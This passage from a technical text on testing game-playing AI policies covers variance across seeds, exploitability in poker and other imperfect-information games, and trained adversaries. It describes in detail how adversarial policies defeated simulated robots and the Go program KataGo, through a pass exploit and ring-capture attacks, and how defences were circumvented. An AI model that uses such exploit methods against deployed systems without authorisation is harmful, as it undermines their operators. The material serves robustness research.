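The same distinction affects how best to use a fixed number of games. Suppose σ is 5 points and the developer can play 1,000 games. Spread evenly over ten runs, the games estimate the method's average with a standard error of 2.2 points. With only one run, the standard error is 5.2 points, and more games could not bring it below 5. But training the extra runs usually costs far more than testing them.

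Luan and colleagues' Connect Four results show that a few training seeds can be misleading. In the first three seeds, Hybrid's win rate was 5.6 points lower than Policy's, but the whole deficit came from one seed. In seven more seeds, Hybrid did better in two, worse in two and tied in three. The differences ranged from −17.2 to +16.7 points and averaged −0.2. Luan and colleagues later played another 800 games with checkpoints from the study, but note that this added no new training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a language model experiment. Three runs with the same training objective each gave a statistically significant effect, but two were positive and one was negative.

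### The GuanDan study

*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (Zou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested one checkpoint thoroughly and then checked whether the method that produced it worked. GuanDan is a card game for two teams of two. A match lasts about 12 rounds, and the winners of each round move up one, two or three levels.

For each action it took, the baseline policy learned to predict the levels its team gained or lost in that round, plus 1 if the team won the match or minus 1 if it lost. Zou and colleagues wanted to know whether extra information about the state of the match would help, since gaining a level can matter more late in a close match than at the start. They trained a separate model to predict the winner from public information and froze it. In the new version, Progress-10, they added the change in the predicted chance of winning to each round's total.

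Both versions started from the same parent policy and used the same network. Each run then had eight training cycles, each with 250 new self-play matches. To compare two policies, Zou and colleagues played matches in pairs, swapping the teams for the second match so that the conditions favored neither policy overall.

They first trained five seeds each of the baseline, Progress-10 and a version with a larger addition. Progress-10 had the best average, so they ran its seed 1 checkpoint on a final test of 1,000 pairs of matches, which they had not used before. It won 57.2% of its matches against the baseline from the same seed and 62.7% against the parent. Against the baseline, it won both matches in 293 pairs, lost both in 150 and split the other 557. The 95% interval for its win rate against the baseline was about 55% to 59%, so luck in the games is very unlikely to explain its lead.

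Zou and colleagues then fixed the plan and the analysis before training five more seeds of each version. For each seed, they compared how well the two versions did against the parent. The table gives the effect of Progress-10 in percentage points of win rate.

| Training seeds | Seeds in which it helped | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 of 5 | +1.7 | −4.0 to +7.4 |
| 6–10 | 0 of 5 | −2.8 | −4.2 to −1.5 |
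| All ten | 3 of 10 | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.3 |

None of the five new seeds favoured Progress-10, and the interval for all ten includes zero. The pooled average doesn't quite match the averages of the two groups of five, which imply about −0.6. The paper may have used a different set of games for the first five seeds. Recalculating the ten-seed interval with the scores printed for those five gives roughly −4.6 to +3.5, which also includes zero.

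The successful checkpoint deserved to pass because it was better than its baseline and its parent, and a developer who needed one good GuanDan policy could use it. However, its score does not show that Progress-10 is a better way to train. The runs in which Progress-10 did worse were not necessarily failures, because both versions tended to improve on the parent. In the first five seeds, the two versions won on average about 58% and 56% of their matches against the parent.

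Zou and colleagues also checked whether the choice of checkpoints could explain the differences between seeds. In 500 new pairs of matches, the difference kept the same sign for four of the first five seeds. Seed 4 went from an apparent gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 2.2, which shows how unreliable the smaller test of 200 pairs could be. They then repeated the selection, using separate games to choose and score checkpoints, and seeds 3 and 5 still showed losses. Selection therefore doesn't explain the overall pattern. The length of training doesn't explain it either, because the difference between the two versions kept changing sign from one cycle to the next. The cause remains unknown, and the study covers only one game and one learning method.

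### Reporting results across seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm with the same settings ten times on a simulated running robot. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked like the results of two different methods. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which may exaggerate the evidence because the test covered the whole of training and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. Henderson and colleagues also criticised papers that reported only the best few runs. They suggested calculating the number of seeds for each experiment rather than giving a universal number. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to do this.

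Agarwal and colleagues measured the uncertainty on a larger scale by running five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that comparing median scores reliably took 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used three or five. Since few laboratories can do that many runs, they recommended reporting a confidence interval, the full distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

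The interquartile mean gives narrower intervals than the median, but it is a poor choice for pass-fail testing because if two runs out of ten collapse, it discards both. A tester who wants to know how often a method fails should report every run's score and the number of failures, with a Wilson interval for the failure rate.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard interval for the average score as the average plus or minus t × s/√n, where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation between them, and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. The margin is 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests of how many seeds its robot simulations needed. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so the study used ten.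 Ten seeds is a reasonable compromise for average scores, but the interval for a failure rate is still wide.

When scores don't follow a bell curve, the textbook recommends a bootstrap interval. The tester draws repeated samples from the results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. The resampling has to follow the structure of the data. D'Oro and colleagues simulated tests in which each app had several tasks, each task had several configurations, and the agent attempted each configuration several times. When they resampled only the attempts, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too raised it to 95%. For a panel test, the equivalent is to resample the training runs first and then the games within each run. This still requires a reasonable number of runs,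 since Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

D'Oro and colleagues did not resample the apps, because they had chosen them deliberately rather than at random. The same reasoning applies to the anchors on a panel. An interval calculated without resampling the anchors covers new games and new seeds against those anchors, but not opponents that the tester left out.

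## Measuring exploitability when the panel is not enough

A panel can miss a policy's most dangerous opponents, however many games and seeds a tester uses. For example, the best of the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots won on average only 75.2% as much as the best newly trained opponent. To find out how badly a policy can lose, a tester has to look directly for the best response to it. A computer can calculate this response in small games, but in large ones the tester has to build or train an exploiter, an opponent made to beat one particular policy. An exploiter's winnings are only a lower bound on how much the policy can lose, since a better exploiter might win more.

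### The formula

Suppose a policy can play either seat of a two-player game, using π₁ when it moves first and π₂ when it moves second. Write π for the pair, u_i(π) for player i's average score when both players use it, and b_i for player i's best response to the other player. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

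NashConv(π) = [u₁(b₁, π₂) − u₁(π)] + [u₂(π₁, b₂) − u₂(π)].

Exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players. If one player's gain is the other's loss, u₁(π) and u₂(π) cancel, which leaves

exploitability(π) = [u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)] / 2.

Exploitability is the average score of a best response that plays each seat half the time. Against the rock-heavy policy, always playing paper wins an average of 0.4 a round from either seat, so NashConv is 0.8 and exploitability is 0.4, as before.

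Averaging over the seats matters when one seat has an advantage. In a game that the first player can always win, even a perfect policy loses to a best response when it moves second. The best response scores +1 moving first and −1 moving second, which averages to 0, the correct exploitability for a perfect policy.

### Exact calculation

Once the policy is fixed, a computer can find the best response in one pass through the tree of possible deals and moves, working back from the ends of the game. At each of the best-responding player's decisions, it keeps the action with the highest value. At the other branches, it adds up the values below, weighting each by how likely the policy or the deal is to lead there.

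Hidden information complicates this, because the best-responding player must choose the same action in all positions that it cannot tell apart, which together are called an information state. Suppose two players each put in one chip and get one card from an ace, a king and a queen. The best-responding player holds the king, so the policy has the ace or the queen with equal probability. The policy bets a second chip with every ace and with half of its queens, which gives the two cases weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Calling loses two chips to the ace and wins two from the queen, for a value of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Folding loses one chip either way, for a value of −0.75, so the best response is to call.

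The calculation visits each position only once, but some games have too many positions even for that. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10¹⁷. At three billion positions a second, one pass would take ten years. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that reduces this to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

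They did so with four shortcuts. The program follows only the public events (the bets and the shared cards) and handles all possible private hands together at each step. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. At the end of a hand, the program sorts the private hands by strength, so it doesn't have to compare every pair. It treats deals that differ only in their suits as one deal, which makes the tree about 21 times smaller. Finally, it splits the tree into 24,570 parts that different processors can solve at the same time.

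Johanson and colleagues then measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Rockhopper was the competition's top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
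| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

If programs pass by losing no more than 10 a hand to Rockhopper, PULPO passes and GS6.IRO fails. The results reverse if programs instead pass by having an exploitability of at most 350. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO, though their match was nearly even.

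For comparison, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 750, one who always calls 1,163 and one who always raises 3,698. Timbers and colleagues give 1,500 for always folding in the same game because they report NashConv rather than exploitability. With a pass mark of 1,000, always folding would pass on exploitability and fail on NashConv, so anyone setting a threshold has to state which measure it uses.

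Most of these programs learned to play a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction, that treats similar hands as the same hand. Measuring exploitability in the simplified game can be misleading. Johanson and colleagues followed two strategies through billions of training steps. Exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. A developer who chose checkpoints by the simplified measure would have kept training past the one that was least exploitable in the full game.

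In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10¹⁶⁰. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. No comparable shortcuts make it possible to calculate exploitability exactly in games this large.

### Exact scores for five larger games

Before 2025, most researchers reported exact exploitability only for very small games, usually Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. For larger games they relied on matches between policies or on approximate exploiters. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released software that calculates exact exploitability for five games with millions of information states, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

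In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one calls the other a liar. The other four games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules. The last column below gives the first player's average score under optimal play, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1.

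| Game | Positions | Information states | Value to first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Many researchers expected general policy gradient methods, such as PPO, to fail at self-play in games with hidden information, so they developed specialised methods instead. Rudolph and colleagues used the software to test this belief by comparing three general methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four specialised ones. NFSP trains against an average of past policies, PSRO uses the double-oracle approach, ESCHER is a form of regret minimisation, and R-NaD adds a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too fast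 or becoming too predictable.

For each of the 35 combinations of game and method, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 sets of training settings with three seeds each. They then reran the five best sets with ten new seeds each, so that lucky results from tuning wouldn't count in the final scores. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs, each 10 million steps long, together took over 345,000 processor hours.

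The general methods had the lowest exploitability overall, at roughly similar levels. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched them in a few cases. ESCHER did badly in every game and PSRO in most of them. In Dark Hex, several PSRO settings reached perfect play with some seeds but not others, so some runs with the same settings would pass and others would fail.

The ranking in head-to-head matches was similar. The general methods beat or matched all the others, and R-NaD again came closest to them. NFSP looked somewhat worse than it had on exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues used exploitability to choose which policies played the matches, which weakens this agreement as evidence. The agreement also concerns large differences between methods, so it doesn't show that matches would order two similar training runs correctly.

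Poor settings probably contributed to the earlier belief. PPO and the other general methods did best with an entropy bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues point out that match results are unreliable for tuning, because a change can help against one opponent and hurt against another. Exact exploitability avoids that problem, since the same threshold applies to every run whichever opponents the tester has.

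They also list the study's limits. Four of the five games are alike, the study tested only one method from each family of specialised methods, and preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving after 10 million steps.

### Local best response, step by step

When a game is too large to solve, a tester can build an exploiter that plays well but not perfectly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a method called local best response to do this for two-player no-limit hold'em. The method needs access to the policy's probabilities to work out how the policy would act with any hand.

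1. **Track the possible hands.** A player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards. The method starts by treating every pair that doesn't include its own cards as equally likely. Each time the policy acts, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the policy would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
2. **Estimate the chance of winning.** The method goes through every way the remaining shared cards could fall and calculates how often its own hand would win against that mix of hands.
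3. **Value a call.** If w is the chance of winning, calling is worth w × (pot) − (1 − w) × (cost of the call). Folding is worth 0.
4. **Value each bet.** For a bet of size a, the method adds up the chance f that the policy folds. It then removes the folded hands from the mix and recalculates the chance of winning as w′. The bet is worth f × (pot) + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (cost of the call + a)].
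5. **Choose the best.** The method takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above 0.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to hold a strong hand, which beats the exploiter's, or a weak one, which loses to it. It checks with all its weak hands and half its strong ones. After a check, the chance that it holds a weak hand rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The pot is 6 chips and the exploiter has nothing to call, so if the exploiter also checks, it wins an average of 2/3 × 6 = 4 chips.

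If the exploiter bets 6, the policy folds a quarter of its weak hands, so f = 1/6 and w′ = 0.6, and the bet is worth 1/6 × 6 + 5/6 × (0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 6) = 5. If the exploiter bets 12, the policy folds half of its weak hands and the same calculation gives 4, so the exploiter bets 6.

The method looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets again afterwards. That assumption is often wrong, but the result is still a valid lower bound on exploitability, because the exploiter plays by the rules of poker and so can't win more on average than a true best response would.

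### What the method won from poker programs

In the 2016 competition, the winning margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Judged by those results alone, the three were almost equally good, and none appeared to have a serious weakness.

Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, and two older versions of Hyperborean. All four had trained on simplified games that grouped similar hands together. A fifth program, here called Full Cards, didn't group any hands but had learned to use only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling also approached the developers of the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but did not get to test it before their deadline.

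The table shows how much the exploiter won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, when it could choose from different sets of bets. In the rows marked "last two", the exploiter could only check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds. The 95% margins of error are between 37 and 163.

| Exploiter's options | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
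|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold or call | Last two | 1,006 | 608 | 496 | – | – |
| Also bet the pot or all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Bet sizes the program trained on | Last two | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

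At its best, the exploiter won more than 3 big blinds a hand from each of the four programs that grouped hands. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much, 0.75 big blinds a hand, if they had folded every hand.

Hyperborean 2014 probably lost mainly because it grouped together hands that it should have played differently. Unfamiliar bet sizes weren't the main cause, since the exploiter won at least as much with the bet sizes that the program had trained on as it did with 56 sizes.

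Slumbot and Act1 also ranked differently in the competition and against the exploiter. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in their matches, but the exploiter won less from Act1 than from any of the other three programs that grouped hands. These results are for programs from 2013 to 2016, and a later one, Libratus, defeated top human players.

### How a weak exploiter gives a false pass

The table also shows how much a program's result depends on the exploiter. Suppose a program passes if the exploiter wins less than 750, the amount a player loses by always folding. When the exploiter can only fold or call, every program except Hyperborean 2013 passes. When it can use 56 bet sizes in all rounds, both Hyperborean programs pass. When it has the same 56 sizes but cannot bet in the first two rounds, all five programs fail.

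Giving the exploiter more freedom could make it weaker. When it could bet from the start, it bet heavily as soon as that looked profitable, before it had learned much about the policy's hand. Large early bets also made the policy fold hands that would have lost more later.

Lisý and Bowling checked the method against three very simple players whose possible losses are easier to work out. These results are in whole big blinds per hand.

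| Exploiter's options | Rounds | Always calls | Calls or raises, half each | Random legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Fold or call | Last two | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Also bet the pot or all-in | All | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Also bet the pot or all-in | Last two | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

The best response to a player who always calls is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything when the chance of winning is above 50%. That happens in half the hands, and the bet wins three times out of four. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand.

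An exploiter that can only fold or call wins nothing from this player, because both sides call to the end and win equally often. A tester who used only this exploiter would conclude that one of the worst possible strategies had no weakness. When larger bets are allowed, the exploiter wins 34, or 49 if it waits for the last two rounds.

The Full Cards program got a similar false pass. When the exploiter used only the bet sizes the program knew, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind a hand. An exact best response limited to the same sizes would have won 90. With 56 sizes, the exploiter won 2,403, and even with five (the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in) it won 1,849. Exploitability can never be below 0, so a negative result like −536 contains no information about it.

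Lower bounds are also unreliable for ranking policies. From the results above, Lisý and Bowling concluded that the player who mixes calls and raises seemed less exploitable than the one who always calls. Timbers and colleagues later used a stronger exploiter and won 47.9 big blinds from the player who mixes and 49.7 from the one who always calls, so most of the apparent difference had come from the earlier exploiter's weakness.

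### Learned best responses

The stronger exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, doesn't depend on rules written for poker. Because the policy under test is fixed, it is part of the environment, and finding a best response to it is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem.

Before each move, ISMCTS-BR calculates the probability of each set of private information the policy might have, as local best response does. It then samples one possibility at a time and plays the game forward, with the policy under test choosing its own moves. Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, but ISMCTS-BR uses a neural network to estimate the value of positions where its search stops. After each game, the network learns from the result and from the moves the search selected.

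Timbers and colleagues first tested their method on policies whose exploitability they knew or could safely assume. Against players that moved at random, it won at least 95% of the possible amount in every game except limit hold'em, where it won 90% and local best response won 65%. Against half-trained policies in seven small games, the method's estimates were between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability.

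But an exploiter that passes such checks can still miss large weaknesses. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response had won 4,020 against the original with the same bet sizes, after Lisý and Bowling set it to wait until the last two rounds. If the pass limit were 2,000, Slumbot would pass against ISMCTS-BR, the newer and more general exploiter, but fail against local best response. A tester with several exploiters should use the highest result.

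Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style Go programs that learned to judge positions in different ways. The first won only 23% of its games against the second, but ISMCTS-BR won about 20% of its games against the first and 40% against the second. A developer who chose by head-to-head results would have picked the second program, even though it looked easier to exploit.

They then trained the exploiter in stages. It started against AlphaZero programs that searched just one line of play before each move, and the number rose in steps to the full 800. Trained this way, the exploiter won around 90% of its games. If the test allowed an exploiter to win at most half the games, both programs would have passed against the exploiter trained from scratch, and the staged training would have shown that this was wrong. (Researchers have also attacked stronger Go programs with specially trained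 adversaries.)

Angliss and colleagues used a simpler approach for the Pokémon agents in VGC-Bench. They took the strongest agent trained with each number of teams (1, 3, 10 and 30) and trained exploiters against it by reinforcement learning. Their method requires a separate exploiter for every team the agent can play, and the agent's exploitability is the highest win rate among these exploiters. An agent that plays well with 29 teams and badly with one therefore gets a bad score.

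The exploiters started from the agent that imitates human players, because an exploiter that starts with random moves may never beat a strong agent and so has nothing to learn from. The imitator was far weaker than the exploiters' targets, having won only 4 of 100 games against the best one-team agent, 5 against the best three-team agent and 13 against the best ten-team agent. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against all four targets.

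The one-team agent had won games against an expert human player and would pass many reasonable panels, yet an opponent trained specifically against it almost never lost. The four results also can't rank the agents, because all of them are at the maximum. The number of training steps each exploiter needed to reach, say, an 80% win rate might still distinguish the agents.

Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker in which always folding and a partly trained policy have nearly the same exploitability (1.00 and 1.01), but ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to beat the partly trained policy. That difference matters if opponents have limited time to practise.

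### What to report, and what a failed search means

A statement such as "our exploiter won 12%" is hard to interpret without the details of the search. The report should include:

- what the exploiter could see, for example only the policy's moves, or its probabilities for every possible hand
- which actions it could take, and any restrictions on when it could take them
- its starting point, such as random weights, an imitation of human play or an exploiter trained against an easier version
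- the number of training steps or games, the computing hardware, and the number of separate attempts
- whether its win rate was still rising when training stopped
- how much it won from policies with known weaknesses

The amount of computing needed can vary widely. Each ISMCTS-BR experiment used about 128 of Google's specialised chips to play games and four more to train the network, while all of VGC-Bench ran on one cluster with eight graphics cards. Local best response needs no training, but a batch of 1,000 poker hands with 56 bet sizes took up to eight hours.

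Angliss and colleagues suggest running more attempts if an exploiter doesn't reach a 100% win rate. The tester should then have the best exploiter play new games and record its score from those, as with a chosen checkpoint.

If an exploiter wins more than the limit over enough new games, the policy's exploitability is above the limit and the policy fails. If the exploiter doesn't, the policy may be sound, or the search may have been too short, too restricted or badly started. Several failed attempts with the same method add little evidence because, like tests against near-duplicate anchors, they may all miss the same strategy. No formula converts ten failed searches into a probability that no exploit exists, because the searches aren't a random sample of all possible opponents.

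When a search finds no exploit, a pass-fail test should report "no exploit found within this budget". Further compute is usually better used to try a different kind of exploiter than to repeat the same one, as the results for Slumbot suggest.

### Will the worst opponent ever appear?

The main objection to these tests is that they can fail a policy over an opponent it will never meet. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could win the full amount from a poker program without knowing its complete strategy in advance. The exploiters for no-limit poker had that advantage, since they could look up what the program would do with every hand. The same programs lost almost nothing to one another in real competition.

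Lowering a policy's exploitability can also worsen its results against weak opponents. PULPO's developers accepted higher exploitability to do better against such opponents, and PULPO won the 2010 competition's bankroll event, which rewarded the most total winnings against all the other entrants. If its purpose was to win that event, rejecting it for an exploitability of 399 would have been a mistake.

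Timbers and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call exploitability and head-to-head results complementary, and say that opponents may have too little access to a policy to realistically search for its weaknesses. But they also argue that a policy trained by self-play has seen only the kinds of play its training produced. Another player may create unfamiliar situations, either on purpose or by playing badly, so the policy's weaknesses can matter even when nobody is trying to exploit them.

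An exploiter also doesn't always need inside knowledge. Angliss and colleagues trained their exploiters by having them play against the frozen agent, and strong human players adapted to it too. A policy that doesn't change gives its opponents unlimited time to find a weakness and tell others about it. If the developer publishes the policy's weights, opponents can also practise in private with as much computing power as they can afford.

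A tester can account for the objection by giving the exploiter access similar to what real opponents will have. If each opponent can play at most 500 games and see only the policy's moves, the exploiter in the main test should also see only the moves, but perhaps play several times as many games in case opponents share what they learn. A second test with full access is still useful. If it finds a serious weakness that the restricted exploiter missed, the policy is safe only while opponents remain restricted, and the developer has to decide how long that will last.

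## Trained adversaries against agents that pass ordinary tests

A policy can beat every opponent on a strong panel and still lose almost every game to an opponent trained against it. Researchers usually call the trained opponent the adversary and the policy it attacks the victim. The adversary is often a bad player in general, so a tester who picks fixed opponents for their strength is unlikely to choose one like it.

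### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, also trained by self-play, won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker won 86% of games. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

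The runner was reacting to the sight of the blocker. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, it won 99% of games against the adversary, though it did worse against the ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone didn't make the runner fall. A panel of an ordinary, a random and a motionless blocker would therefore have missed the fault.

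Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate dropped to about 10%, but the retrained runner lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. A second version, trained against both opponents, kept more of that ability, though the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from just under half to 57%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on each version, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner up.

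These robots played below human level, so their weakness might have come from poor training. KataGo was a harder test because it was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

### Training an adversary for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by self-play. It can play the move its neural network suggests or search ahead first. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

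In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked a network they call Latest. They estimate that it plays like a top-100 European player without search, and that with a search of 4,096 visits it plays far better than any human. They could run the network on any position but did not use its weights.

The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary began with random weights, Wang and colleagues first trained it against an earlier KataGo checkpoint and moved it to a later one whenever it won more than half its games.

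The first adversary took about 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train Latest. It holds one corner of the board and leaves a few stones scattered over the rest. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. KataGo trained under computer Go rules that give it no points for areas that still contain enemy stones, so it loses. In a sample of 250 games, Latest passed and lost 247 times, and each time its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

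This program, called the pass-adversary, arguably exploits a scoring rule and reveals little about KataGo's play. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by letting KataGo pass only when passing can't change the result, and then trained a second adversary against the protected program. This training had 28 stages, from a weak early checkpoint to Latest with 131,072 visits, and took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train Latest.

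The second program, the cyclic-adversary, wins by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts the same empty points several times as information travels around the ring, which makes the ring look safe.

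### Win rates with and without search

The cyclic-adversary also beats Latest without the rule on passing. Wang and colleagues gave the adversary 600 visits a move and varied KataGo's search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97%) |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 (72%) |

Search helps, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had made its losing mistake, and it chose a losing move in all five.

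By contrast, the pass-adversary's win rate against Latest fell from almost 100% without search to 15% when KataGo had just 8 visits, and at 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. A tester with only this adversary would have concluded that a little search solves the problem.

### A novice that beats a superhuman program

A member of the research team who was new to Go beat both adversaries. The adversaries beat KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice, so the wins form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The cyclic-adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was handicapped in these games because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

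The attack transfers to other programs, though weakly without further training. The unchanged cyclic-adversary won 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that Wang and colleagues expect to be superhuman. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can use the strategy more flexibly. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the strategy against several more Go programs.

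This is relevant to the objection that the worst opponent may never appear. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. But once the strategy was public, an opponent could use it without the network or a computer.

### A result against one anchor

The pass-adversary is an extreme case of a policy whose score depends on the anchor. Its strongest checkpoint won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. Against cp127, a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, the adversary's win rate fell to about 22% as the adversary trained further. If a policy had to win at least half its games to pass, the adversary would pass with Latest as the anchor and fail with cp127.

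cp127 is the weaker network, so difficulty can't explain the adversary's low score against it. For much of its training, the adversary had beaten both networks in more than 90% of games. Its score against cp127 then fell sharply while its score against Latest stayed near 100%, so a developer who watched only the score against Latest would have seen nothing wrong. The 22% figure comes from tests of 50 games and could easily be off by 10 points, but an error of that size is far too small to close the gap.

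Wang and colleagues tried some simple scripted attackers, including one that plays random legal moves and passes when passing would win. It beat cp127 without search in every game. None of the scripted attackers won half their games against Latest. The random player did much better than the pass-adversary against cp127 but much worse against Latest. Testing against it would have exposed cp127's fault with very little compute.

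### Known and newly trained adversaries

With the rule on passing in place, the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against KataGo. But when this protected KataGo played without search, it lost every game to the cyclic-adversary.

The rule also created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whoever moves next loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, but the rule prevented the protected program from passing. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and beat the protected program, but it lost to the original program.

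In December 2022, Wu added positions with ring-shaped groups to KataGo's training. Only 0.08% of its self-play games started from them, but by May 2023 the cyclic-adversary was winning 6% of games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when it used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary another 1,155 GPU-days of training, mostly against the updated network. It won 188 of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits with a variation of the same attack.

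In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The first was nine rounds of training, in each of which a KataGo network trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the updated network. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the trouble with rings.

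The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with the defended program's visits per move in brackets where the studies report them.

| Defence | Known adversary | Newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on passing | 0% | 100% (no search), 96% (4,096) |
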